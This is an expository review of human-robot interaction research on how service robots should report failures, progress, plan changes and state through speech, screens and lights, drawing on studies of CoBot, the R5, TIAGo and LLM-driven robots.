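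People seem to want a robot to speak when it fails. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) studied a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies that used speech and lights to direct people to the right drawer. The researchers led participants to believe that the cart was autonomous, but an operator behind or beside it made it fail in four ways: it gave an incomplete instruction ("Open the drawer"), responded three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer or failed to understand the request. The 41 participants included 12 healthcare workers. When asked how the robot should have recovered, participants strongly preferred spoken responses to non-verbal ones or a mixture of the two. As the failures continued, participants became less confused but more frustrated. By the third identical message, people probably understand the problem and want a way round it, such as the phone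 number of a colleague who can help.

### Which explanations help people find the cause

An instruction is enough when the robot knows the remedy. When it doesn't, the person has to work one out, and an explanation can help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what it should contain. Seventy people without expert knowledge watched a simulated robot fail to carry items from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They had to identify the cause and choose a solution, first without explanations and then with one of these:

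- no explanation
- the failed action: "Robot could not find the object."
- the failed action and the reason: the object was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last successful one: the robot had finished scanning but could not find the object
- all three pieces of information

Explanations that gave the reason for a failure clearly improved people's ability to identify its cause, as did those that mentioned the last successful action. There was weaker evidence that explanations helped people choose the right solution, but the fullest explanation did best overall. It was especially useful for internal failures, which people could not see. For example, an onlooker can see that a milk carton is out of reach, but not that the software has failed to separate it from the background.

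Each group had only 13 to 15 people, and the researchers chose failures that ordinary users could be expected to understand. A full explanation of a more technical fault, such as a failed circuit board, would not help a nurse repair it.

Das and colleagues also trained a model to write the fullest type of explanation. In a second study with 41 people, its explanations worked about as well as those the researchers had written. However, across ten versions of the model, an average of about 18% of the explanations did not match the correct one, and some gave the wrong cause. If a robot reports that a cup is too far away when it is actually hidden, the owner may move the cup closer and leave it just as hard to see. Software that generates explanations therefore needs a way to flag uncertain ones.

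LeMasurier and colleagues compared three kinds of message in an online study. Each of 186 participants watched three videos of the screw-picking robot failing. The basic message was "I could not complete my task." A second kind named the failed step and the action behind it, roughly "I could not pick the screw because I was not able to detect the screw." The third kind used the assumption checkers to give the reason before the robot attempted an action that would fail. This is how many participants then picked the right cause from a list:

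| Actual cause | Basic message | Failed step | Reason, given early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray for the screws was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Messages that report what the software tried to do, like the second kind, can lead people to the wrong repair. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard this kind of message thought the robot had failed to see screws that were there, compared with 5% of those who heard the basic message. "Not able to detect the screw" was literally true, but it made people suspect the camera when the bin only needed refilling.

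The third kind of message was also the most popular, with 127 participants preferring it. It differed from the others in content and timing, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The content probably explains most of the gain in understanding, since people answered after the video had ended. An early warning may also let somebody refill the bin before the robot has to stop.

Participants who heard only the basic message were often wrong but still fairly confident (5.2 out of 7 on average). A ward may therefore need better error messages even if nobody there asks for them.

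### Does it help if a robot admits its mistakes?

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, compared robots that noticed their mistakes with robots that did not. At the University of Melbourne, 54 people, mostly students and staff, each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The puzzles were tangrams, in which seven flat pieces fill an outline. The robot placed four of the pieces and the person placed three. The first puzzle went smoothly, and the robot failed deliberately in the second, fourth and sixth. There were three types of failure:

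- **Freezing:** the robot stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- **Planning:** it put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged.
- **Grasping:** it did not close its gripper fully, and went through the motions of placing a piece it had not picked up.

The robot also showed one of three levels of awareness. With no awareness, it carried on in silence. With partial awareness, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. With full awareness, it apologised and named the mistake, for example "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object." At this level, it also corrected planning and grasping failures. Every participant experienced all three levels.

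Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle and fell to 5.69 after the first failure. For grasping and planning failures, people trusted the robot significantly more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. They also rated it as more intelligent, although for planning failures only full awareness made a clear difference. The study found no significant difference between partial and full awareness for either type of failure.

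Even a vague admission of failure helped, which is encouraging for robots that can detect a failure but not its cause. When the robot said nothing, people were unsure what to do. One said, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another, seeing the robot misplace a triangle, thought they had misread the puzzle. When the robot showed partial awareness, some participants were glad to help, while others felt that it was handing them its own work.

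The results do not show how much of the benefit of full awareness came from the robot's explanations, because after planning and grasping failures the robot also fixed the mistake. A robot that explained the mistake perfectly but left the triangle in the wrong place might have scored no better than one with partial awareness.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether three different failures are worse than the same failure three times. Eighteen participants saw one type of failure repeated, and 36 saw all three types. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. After the second failure, the robot seemed less intelligent to participants who had seen different types, perhaps because they suspected a wider problem, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

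### Should a robot announce a brief freeze?

When the robot froze, announcing the problem made no significant difference to trust or perceived intelligence. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that announcing a short freeze may backfire, because many people treat a pause as normal "processing time" until the robot calls it a technical problem. They also write in their discussion that the announcement reduced both ratings, but their statistical tests do not support a firm claim of harm. The study had a modest number of participants, so the announcement may have had a small effect in either direction.

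The robot in this study spoke only after it had recovered. "I froze for a few seconds" is of little use to someone who has just watched it happen. A message during the pause could be much more useful, particularly in a corridor, where people need to know whether the robot is about to move. The robot could first say "Planning a route. Please wait or pass on the left," and then report a problem if the pause lasts longer than expected.

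Another experiment suggests that a freeze greatly lowers people's confidence in a robot if it never finishes the job. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos online of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The average score fell by 3.4 points after the robot failed to grip the bottle, and by 2.5 after it froze for 15 seconds and gave up. The robot in the Melbourne study also froze for 15 seconds, but it then placed its piece.

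Choosing the wrong object lowered the score less. Putting a stapler in the bin lowered it by 0.7, and putting a reusable flask in the bin did not lower it at all. Of those who saw the flask go in, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. The statistical evidence for a difference between the types of failure was weak, falling just short of the researchers' threshold. But if people judge a robot by how smoothly it moves, they may miss the kind of mistake that matters most on a ward, where a robot could smoothly hand over the wrong drug.

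### Apologies and promises

Tabatabaei and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that explanations, apologies and promises to do better are the most effective verbal ways to restore trust. Specific explanations work better than general ones, and adding an apology can help further. Promises are riskier. In one experiment, a promise restored more trust than a simple explanation did, but in another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

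Restoring a user's trust is good only if the robot deserves it. An apology for a jammed wheel does not make another jam less likely, but it may reassure a nurse enough that she sends the next urgent delivery with the same robot. "Sorry for the delay" is harmless, but a robot should say "This will not happen again" only if somebody has repaired the wheel. Telling the nurse "The wheel has jammed twice this week and is due for repair on Friday" may lower her trust, but it would help her more than reassurance.

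### When can a robot recover without comment?

Robots fix many of their own failures, for example by backing away from an obstacle or trying a second grip. Violette and colleagues' results support doing this quietly. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, without apologizing or explaining, people's bets did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen no failure. Even after a failure with no recovery, most people regained trust once they had seen two successful attempts, although their scores stayed slightly lower than those of people who had seen the robot succeed every time. In another experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues describe, robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than those that waited for approval.

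Silence also saves interruptions. If a robot makes ten small recoveries on the way to a ward, a nurse does not want ten messages.

If a robot stays silent, people may not understand what it has done. Participants in Violette and colleagues' study knew the task and could see the bottle land in the bin, but someone waiting on another floor sees only that the delivery is late or that the robot has brought something different.

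A successful recovery can also hide damage. If a robot drops a packet of medication, picks it up and delivers it on time, the task looks complete, but the nurse needs to know about the fall because a vial may have cracked. The nurse also needs to know if the robot replaced a missing item with a similar one.

It therefore makes sense to base the decision on what the recovery changed for people:

| Situation | What to tell people |
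|---|---|
| The robot backed up and found a way round, with no real delay | Nothing at the time |
| It will be late | The recipient gets a new arrival time and the reason |
| It dropped, swapped or may have damaged something | The recipient gets a message before using the item |
| It stopped or turned suddenly near someone | A short spoken or visible message on the spot |
| It keeps recovering at the same place | The technician gets a summary |

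The robot should log every recovery, including those it does not announce, so that an event recorder or a service page can show them later. One failed grip means little, but if second attempts rise from 2 a day to 15, the gripper may be wearing out. Because every delivery would still arrive, nobody would know without the log that the robot might soon need repair.

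## Task plan: what is done and what remains

When a robot is working normally, the people waiting for it mostly want to know how far along it is. They can see this from its task plan, but the robot can list the remaining steps only if its software has worked them out in advance, and many robots decide what to do as they go.

### A fixed list: CoBot's nine-step delivery

CoBot, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University, carries objects between rooms on different floors. It cannot load its own basket or operate a lift, so it asks people for help. Baraka and Veloso, in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, break down a delivery from room 7002 on the seventh floor to room 3201 on the third into nine steps. The subtasks and times in this table are illustrative:

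| Step | What CoBot does | Subtask | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives to room 7002 | Collect | 2 |
| 2 | Waits for someone to load the object and confirm | Collect | 1 |
| 3 | Drives to the lift | Change floors | 2 |
| 4 | Asks for help taking the lift to the third floor | Change floors | 3 |
| 5 | Drives into the lift | Change floors | 0.5 |
| 6 | Asks someone to say when it has reached the right floor | Change floors | 1 |
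| 7 | Drives out of the lift | Change floors | 0.5 |
| 8 | Drives to room 3201 | Deliver | 3 |
| 9 | Waits for someone to take the object and confirm | Deliver | 2 |

A display needs only the list and the number of the current step to show this plan. At step 4, three steps are done, one is in progress and five remain. "Remaining subtasks" is well defined here because the whole list exists before CoBot sets off and each step has a clear end.

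A count of steps is still a poor measure of progress. After step 7, CoBot has finished 78% of its steps but used only 67% of the time (10 of 15 minutes). When CoBot escorts a visitor, Baraka and Veloso instead calculate how much of the route it has covered. That suits someone walking beside the robot, but during a delivery the figure would stop rising while CoBot waited at the lift, and the person in room 3201 might think it had broken down.

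Four of the nine steps (2, 4, 6 and 9) end only when a person does something. The display can therefore show exactly which steps remain even when it cannot reliably estimate how long they will take.

### State machines and behaviour trees

A fixed list can't represent what happens if nobody comes to help at the lift. Many robots therefore use a state machine, a set of states, such as "driving" and "waiting for help", with rules for moving between them. The software stores the current state, so a display can highlight it. The remaining steps depend on which rules will apply. For example, if CoBot gave up on one lift after five minutes and drove to another, it would go through "driving" and "waiting for help" again. A display can show the usual remaining steps, but should label them as what the robot expects to do.

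Behaviour trees, which come from computer games, are becoming more common in robotics, and the ROS navigation software switched to them with ROS 2. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. Actions and checks sit at the ends of the branches, and the nodes above them control the order. The software sends a signal called a tick down from the top several times a second or so, and each node that receives it reports success, failure or "running" to the node above. A sequence node succeeds only if all its branches do, while a selector (or fallback) node treats its branches as alternatives and needs just one to succeed.

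Suppose a delivery tree has a sequence of three branches: check that the packet is on board, drive to the ward, and hand over the packet. *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021) explains that a sequence keeps ticking the earlier branches while a later one is running. If someone removes the packet while the robot is driving, the check fails on the next tick, and a step the display had marked as done is no longer done.

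Ghzouli and colleagues point out that a behaviour tree, unlike a state machine, does not explicitly store its current state. A display has to work out the robot's progress from the latest report from each node, and it can easily get this wrong. For example, if a selector contains three alternative ways of reaching the ward, a display that counts every branch as a remaining step would suggest that the robot must make the trip three times.

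Failure reports can also mislead. Ghzouli and colleagues show the behavior tree of a safety inspection robot that fetches the next point on its round, drives there and explores the area, repeating this up to ten times. When no points are left, the fetch step fails, and the node above it turns that failure into a success because the round is complete. A display that showed every failed node in red would therefore signal an error when the robot had finished its round.

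### A reactive plan: six drives and no last step

Some robots have no sequence to finish. The R5, a small tracked robot built at the University of Bath, searches a space for people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, describe its reactive plan, which consists of six goals, called drives, in order of priority:

| Drive | What sets it off | What the robot does |
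|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and an obstacle is close | Shuts down for a fixed time to save power |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | It senses heat near an obstacle, some distance from the last person it found | Moves and flashes lights so that the person will move and confirm the detection |
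| Emergency Avoid | An obstacle is very close | Backs up and turns |
| Roam | It is not asleep | Explores and steers round obstacles |

Sleep's priority starts very low and rises over time. The R5 sleeps only near an obstacle, because someone could trip over a robot in the middle of the floor, and it never sleeps while confirming that it has found a person.

A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one before it finishes. The R5 might roam for ten minutes, or back away from a wall within seconds. A count of remaining subtasks makes no sense for this robot, but a display can show which drive is active and what could interrupt it, for example "Exploring. Will stop if it detects a person."

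### When a language model chooses each step

Robots that use AI models often choose one step at a time. In *HomeBody*, for example, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University and Caltech connect OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot first explores a room and stores what it sees. When given an instruction, the model chooses from a set of skills, such as navigating, picking up and placing objects, and opening a drawer. It uses the result of each skill to decide what to do next.

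In one demonstration, the G1 had to gather all the coffee bags in a kitchen and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad, without being given a list of actions. A display could accurately show the instruction, the skills the robot had completed and the one in progress. Any later steps it showed would be predictions, since the robot may drop a carton or find another coffee bag.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a restaurant robot that works in a similar way. After each skill, the software sends the steps so far to a language model, which returns either the next step or "Done". The software therefore cannot identify the last step until the robot has finished it. *HumanCLAW* (2026) describes an agent that makes such decisions more than once a second, too often for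 a display to list each one.

The model could also list the steps it expects to take, but the robot might not follow them. For the kitchen task, counting results may be more useful than counting steps, as in "Four coffee bags moved. Looking for more." A user can check the count by looking at the kitchen island, and it stays correct if the robot changes its approach.

A model can also estimate progress from camera images. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models by asking them what percentage of a task was complete, after telling them that the figure could rise or fall at any moment. A progress bar based on such estimates would sometimes move backwards. That is correct if the robot has just dropped something, but the display should show the reason.

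Using a language model does not always mean choosing one step at a time. SHRIMP, a system for planning kitchen tasks with two robot arms, has a language model write the whole plan before the arms move. The result is a list, much like CoBot's. How a display should describe the remaining work depends on when the software commits to its steps:

| Form of plan | What a display can show as "remaining" | Example |
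|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The steps not yet done | "Next: lift, then room 3201" |
| State machine | The usual path from the current state | "Next: lift. If nobody helps, it will try the east lift." |
| Behaviour tree | The branches it still needs, without unused alternatives | "Driving to Ward 4, then handing over" |
| Reactive plan | What could change its behaviour | "Exploring. Will stop if it detects a person." |
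| Steps chosen by a model | A forecast, labelled as one | "Probably next: the juice cartons" |

### Can people follow a live plan?

Wortham and colleagues tested whether seeing the R5's plan helped people who knew nothing about the robot. Their display showed the drives as labelled boxes that lit up when they became active. Nobody explained the display to the participants.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. Twenty-three of them saw a version that included the plan. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which version they had seen gave each answer up to two points, for a maximum of six.

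In the second experiment, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself. A large monitor beside the pen showed the live plan to 27 of them and was off for the other 28.

| | Online, no plan | Online, plan | On site, no plan | On site, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
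| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

Understanding improved by a similar and statistically significant amount in both experiments. The on-site analysis also included a reworded question about why the robot stopped, so it is safer to compare groups within each experiment than scores across the two experiments.

Without the plan, 68% of the online participants said they understood what the robot was trying to do, yet they scored less than a third of the available points. People who do not understand a robot may therefore see no reason to look at its plan.

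Even with the plan, participants scored little more than half marks on average, and some with science or engineering degrees still thought the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours. The display lit up "Sleep" whenever the robot slept, but only one of the 23 people who saw this in the video gave sleep as the reason it stopped. This was partly due to the question, since the robot also stopped briefly to scan. But "Sleep" may mean little to someone who doesn't know that the robot shuts down to save power, so "Resting to save battery" would be clearer.

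The finding that the plan made the robot seem to be "thinking" is weaker, because it was at the very edge of statistical significance online and not significant on site. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, later showed some of 45 participants a phone app that drew the R5's plan next to the robot in the camera picture. About half of each group, with and without the app, thought the robot was thinking. None of these studies found that the plan made the robot seem more intelligent.

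A robot can also communicate its plan through speech. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot say its choices as it made them, which improved understanding about as much as the screen had. Speech would help someone who cannot see the display, but a robot that announced every change of drive would soon annoy people on a ward.

### Reports from a robot in another room

People watching the R5 could at least compare the plan with the robot's movements. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026) examines a robot that people could not see. Thirty participants asked for an item such as water or fruit, which a mobile robot with an arm fetched from another room. Each participant tried two versions. In one, the robot reported nothing unless the task failed altogether. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the participant and reported progress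 by voice and on its tablet, using seven states: idle, navigating, searching, grasping, failed, recovering and delivering.

| | No reports | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Understanding of what was happening (out of 5) | 3.12 | 4.31 |
| Reliability and sense of control (out of 5) | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| Time to start the task | 33 s | 50 s |
| Total time | 196 s | 187 s |

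The difference in total time was not statistically significant. Of the participants, 83% preferred the version with reports, 10% preferred the one without, and 7% had no preference.

Zhao and colleagues treat the rise in attention as a benefit because people stayed engaged with the task, but it could be a drawback for someone with other things to do. Multiplying the average shares by the average time the robot spent on the task gives about 26 seconds of attention without reports and 116 seconds with them. A person who sends a robot for water so that she can keep working would then spend an extra minute and a half watching it. The study did not measure workload, so we don't know whether participants found this tiring. They were also trying out a new robot in a laboratory, where following its progress was probably more interesting than it would be after many trips.

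The two versions also differed in how a failure was handled. When the robot failed in the version with reports, Pepper asked whether it should try again and waited for the participant to agree. In the other version, it tried again by itself. Some of the higher ratings for control may therefore come from being asked, which a progress display alone would not provide. Waiting for consent could also delay the task in ordinary use, for example if the robot dropped a bottle while its owner was in the garden.

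The results support telling people what an unseen robot is doing, but not necessarily telling them everything as it happens. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not test intermediate designs, such as reporting only failures. A quiet progress display with a spoken message for failures might help people understand the robot nearly as well and leave them free to do something else.

### Time left or the latest event

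In *Talking About Task Progress*, Broz, Di Nuovo and colleagues (2015) tested what people want to hear from a robot while they are busy. Twenty participants ordered a pretend meal through a tablet and read magazines while they waited. Each tried three versions of the robot's updates. In all three, the robot confirmed the order and, five minutes later, announced the delivery. In the second, it also reported that the meal was ready and on its way. In the third, it gave an estimated time and later corrected it.

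Participants rated the time estimates most useful, with a median of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4 for the event report and 3 when the robot gave neither. The gap was wider on whether the robot had told them enough about when the meal would arrive, with scores of 5 for the times, 2.5 for the event report and 2 for neither. When they had to choose one version, 79% chose the times and 21% the event report. One participant wrote that they did not care when the food was ready, "but only when it would actually be delivered."

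In the version with time estimates, the robot spoke four times in five minutes, and participants did not find this excessive. But the robot first promised the meal in seven minutes and then shortened the wait, so the meal arrived about two and a half minutes early. Participants might have liked the updates much less if the estimate had kept getting later. The participants were students and staff at a university, whereas the project was developing robots for older people at home.

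Broz and colleagues expect reports of events to become more useful when something goes wrong. They did not test this, but it seems likely. If the robot's estimated arrival slips from 14:10 to 14:25, a nurse will want to know whether it is waiting for the lift or has lost the medication. Some participants wanted both kinds of information, and a short message can include both: "Arriving about 14:25. Waiting for the lift."

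CoBot's delivery shows why a single arrival time can be too precise. In the illustrative table, driving takes 8 minutes and the steps that depend on people take 7, but the wait for help at the lift could be 30 seconds or 20 minutes. Software could use records of earlier deliveries to give a range, such as "between 14:10 and 14:25". While CoBot is waiting, the software could also show how long the delivery will take once someone helps, such as "About 5 minutes after someone helps it into the lift". This is more accurate than a clock time that keeps getting later, and it may prompt somebody to help.

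If a robot chooses its steps as it goes, its software can estimate the remaining time from similar past tasks or show a time for the current step only, such as "About 3 minutes to finish this shelf." Showing a time for one step is better than inventing one for the whole kitchen.

A time estimate also helps people notice when a robot is stuck. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display for people working with a warehouse robot. The display shows how long each command should take, so users can tell whether the robot is still working or needs attention. The original estimate should stay visible, because if the software resets the time to "2 minutes left" every two minutes, users will never see that the job is running late.

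### How much detail to show

One step in a plan can contain many smaller ones. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the robot arms are given high-level actions, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. That action consists of nine low-level ones: seven arm movements, plus closing and opening the gripper. A plan to clear five objects from a table therefore has five high-level steps and 45 low-level ones.

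SHRIMP first shows the high-level actions, and users can expand any of them to see or change the details. Schroder and colleagues tested the system with 35 people, who each tried the full version, a version with only the high-level plan and a version with no visible plan. The full version gave people a greater sense of control than the version with no visible plan, and made the robot seem more transparent. However, these people were preparing a plan, and someone waiting for a delivery has less reason to open the details.

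The phone app for the R5 follows the same approach. It lists only the drives at first. Tapping one opens the steps beneath it and hides the other drives to save space.

The recipient in room 3201 needs one line from CoBot with the current subtask and the arrival time. A person standing at the lift needs to see step 4, because it is a request for help. The technician may want all nine steps with the time each one took. If step 4 regularly takes ten minutes, the robot is not faulty, but the building may need a better arrangement for the lift.

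### When the plan changes

Suppose CoBot's lift is out of order and the software finds a route through another part of the building. The new plan has twelve steps, so the display jumps from "step 4 of 9" to "step 4 of 12". To someone who doesn't know the route changed, the robot appears to have lost progress. A better message gives the change and its effect: "Lift out of order. Using the east lift. Now arriving about 14:25, not 14:10."

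Walker, Jiang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* that when a plan fails, the planning software should be able to explain how the world differed from what it had assumed. In this case, it had assumed that the lift was working. The explanation is useful because people can correct it. If a porter knows that the lift is working again, they can report this and the robot can go back to the shorter route.

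As with recoveries from errors, people need to hear about a change of plan only if it affects the arrival time, the result or their own part in the task. The display should also keep the earlier plan. SHRIMP lists each revised plan under the one it came from, and users can go back to an earlier version. On a ward, staff could use this history to see that the robot had planned to visit Ward 4 first and when the plan changed.

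A robot sometimes has to repeat a completed step, for example when a packet falls out of its basket. If the display removes the tick beside "Collect", people may think they misread it. The display could instead leave the tick and add a new step, "Collect again: the packet fell out near the lift."

People may also want a say in the new plan. Broz and colleagues give the example of a delay that clashes with another commitment that the software has no information about. The user might then prefer to cancel or choose another day. The researchers also warn that it is difficult to work out a short list of sensible alternatives, particularly for users who do not know how the system works. Two options with clear results, such as "Deliver at 15:00" and "Cancel and return the item", would be a reasonable start.

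### Pausing, reordering and cancelling

A plan is more useful if people can act on it. Walker and colleagues want robots to respond to questions, interruptions and new requests during a task, and people can interrupt CoBot through its touch screen. But each control needs rules about when it works and what the robot does after someone uses it.

A pause should take effect at once if someone's safety is at risk. Otherwise, the robot may need to reach a suitable place first. If a user pauses CoBot at step 5, it could block the lift doors, so the screen might show "Will pause after leaving the lift", with a separate button for an immediate stop.

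Cancelling a step does not undo the steps before it. What should happen to CoBot's delivery depends on how far it has got:

| When the user cancels | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Before anyone loads the object | Drop the job and take the next one |
| After loading, on the seventh floor | Offer to take the object back to room 7002 |
| In the lift | Get out first, then ask where to take the object |
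| Outside room 3201 | Ask whether to hand over the object or return it |

Before the user confirms a cancellation, the screen should show what will happen, as in "Cancel and return the package to room 7002?" The robot also needs to check that the command still makes sense when the command arrives. If a phone shows step 3 because of an outdated status, the user may be trying to cancel a trip to the lift when CoBot is already on the third floor.

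CoBot has to collect an object before it can deliver it, so a screen should not let users swap those steps. If the robot has packages for two rooms, though, a user could reasonably change which room it visits first. SHRIMP lets people reorder steps, add new ones, change a step's settings or describe the change they want in words. They can then watch a simulation of the revised plan before the real arms carry it out, and may see, for example, that a bowl would miss the box.

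Ordinary language makes changes easier to request but leaves more room for misunderstanding. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, used ordinary language to make a robot clean a whole tray instead of just the top part. After each request, they rated whether the new plan matched it. A home robot could include the same check by showing the revised steps and waiting for approval, at least when a mistake would be hard to undo.

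Reactive robots need different controls. The R5, for example, has no next step to cancel. A user could instead turn off a whole drive, but the software should not allow this for Emergency Avoid. With a robot like HomeBody, a user could tell the model not to open the medicine drawer. It would be safer if the software also blocked the drawer-opening skill for that drawer, in case the model does not follow the instruction.

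Terashima and colleagues reduced the controls to a single button on a tablet. Pressing it signals to the restaurant robot only that something has gone wrong. A language model then uses the customer's order and the list of completed steps to work out what failed and choose a new action. The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials (55%) without the button, and in 43 of 50 (86%) with the button and a different set of participants.

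The button explains only part of that difference. People used it to rescue 8 of the 50 deliveries, so 35 (70%) succeeded without help, still well above the 55% in the first experiment. The rest of the improvement may be chance or some other difference between the two experiments. People in the second experiment were also less anxious about the robot, averaging 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1, although most of them never pressed the button. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a way to correct the robot was reassuring, but the robot also made fewer mistakes, which would reassure people too.

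Some participants did not press the button because they did not notice that the robot had failed. They were standing close to the robot at an event, and people who are busy elsewhere would probably miss more failures. Terashima and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a display that makes its state clear whenever someone looks. If the tablet had shown "Bringing: orange juice" as the robot set off, a customer who had ordered apple juice could have pressed the button before the wrong drink arrived.

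## Lights, sounds, screens and projections

A message on the restaurant robot's tablet would reach only customers close enough to read it. Designers can choose from several other channels, which differ in how far they carry, how long they last, how much detail they hold and who can receive them:

| Channel | Distance | How long it lasts | Detail | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status light | Across a hall, if nothing is in the way | As long as the state does | A handful of meanings | Anyone who can see it and knows the code |
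| Tone | Nearby, including round corners | A second or two | Very little | Anyone who can hear it and knows the code |
| Speech | A few metres | One sentence | High | Anyone who can hear it and knows the language |
| Screen on the robot | A metre or two for text | As long as needed | High | Anyone who can read it and is on the right side of the robot |
| Floor projection | A few metres | As long as needed | Arrows and short words | Anyone looking at the floor, if the light is dim enough |
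| Phone app | Anywhere with a connection | As long as needed | Very high | People with the app and access |
| Augmented reality | Wherever the robot is in view | While the user holds up a phone or wears a headset | Very high | People with the device and access |

People come and go, so it matters how long a message lasts. A nurse who enters the corridor ten seconds after the robot has asked for help misses the spoken request but could still see a light. Baraka and Veloso added lights to CoBot, Carnegie Mellon's delivery robot, because speech is over in seconds and people at a distance can neither hear it nor read the screen.

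A phone app, by contrast, suits the nurse on Ward 4, who is nowhere near the robot, but does nothing for a bystander. One such app draws the R5's plan beside the robot in the phone's camera picture. The user needs an Android phone with the app, has to connect it to the server that receives the robot's data, and must then drag a yellow rectangle over the robot so that the software can track it (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019, *Robots That Make Sense*). A patient deciding whether to walk past has a few seconds and no reason to suspect that an app exists. A printed QR code would remove some of the steps, but the patient would still have to stop, take out a phone and wait for a page to load, possibly in the robot's path. Any information a bystander needs should therefore be on the robot or on the floor around it.

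### How CoBot's software chooses a light signal

CoBot's software tracks far more than a strip of coloured lights can show, including its task, route, speed, battery level and sensor faults. Baraka and Veloso use four steps to reduce this information to one signal.

One design starts with ten robot states that matter to people, including charging, turning, waiting for someone to load an object and having a faulty component. Each state is defined by a true-or-false test on the robot's data. For example, "blocked by an obstacle" is true when the path is blocked and the current task is to drive somewhere.

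Several states can be true at once, so the software also has to rank them to decide which to show. If CoBot is escorting a visitor and someone steps in front of it, "blocked" outranks "escorting". Asking for help at a lift also outranks escorting, because the visitor can't go any further until somebody helps.

Robot states with similar meanings share a signal, because people can learn only a few signals. Escorting and charging both count as progress towards a known goal. Obstacles, faulty components and interruptions by a user all count as interruptions. Waiting at a lift, for a load or for someone to press "Done" counts as waiting for a person.

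Finally, each group gets a colour, a pattern and a speed, and the software can adjust the signal as the situation changes. A progress bar fills as the visitor nears the destination, and a "blocked" signal could become more noticeable the longer the robot is stuck. These are the signals CoBot ended up with:

| Situation | Signal |
|---|---|
| Progress towards a goal | A green bar that fills from the bottom, on a faint dark blue background |
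| Interrupted | Red, brightening quickly and fading slowly, every 1.5 seconds |
| Waiting for a person | Soft blue, pulsing slowly, every 2 seconds |
| Nothing to report | Steady soft blue |

Each cycle of the red pulse lasts 1.5 seconds. The light brightens for a quarter of that time, about 0.4 seconds, and fades for the remaining 1.1 seconds. The designers wanted the pulse to look as if the robot were pushing against the obstacle.

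Grouping several states under one light signal keeps the code short but discards information that people may need. Baraka and Veloso argue that the light need not show why the robot was interrupted, because speech or a screen can add the reason. That is sensible if the robot has another channel. CoBot's red light looks the same whether the robot is blocked by a bed, which a nurse can move, or has a broken motor, which a nurse cannot repair.

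CoBot has a second strip around its base, which shows upcoming turns and indicates speed by colour: green for slow, orange for medium and red for fast. Red on the body means the robot has been stopped, but red at the base means it is moving quickly, so someone who has learned one meaning could easily misread the other.

### Three studies of CoBot's lights

To choose the signals, Baraka and Veloso asked 38 people with expertise in robotics, design or engineering to watch videos of CoBot and pick the best pattern, speed and colour for three situations. For a blocked robot, 53% chose red and 29% orange. For a robot waiting for help, the most popular colour was soft blue, chosen by 39%. Opinions on the best pattern for a blocked robot were more divided, and the differences could plausibly be due to chance.

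The experts' favourite way to show progress was a bar that changed from red to green. Once CoBot was in use, this confused people, because they had learned that red meant "blocked" but saw it while the robot was carrying out its task. People with the most common form of colour blindness also mix up red and green. The researchers kept the green bar and made the background dark blue.

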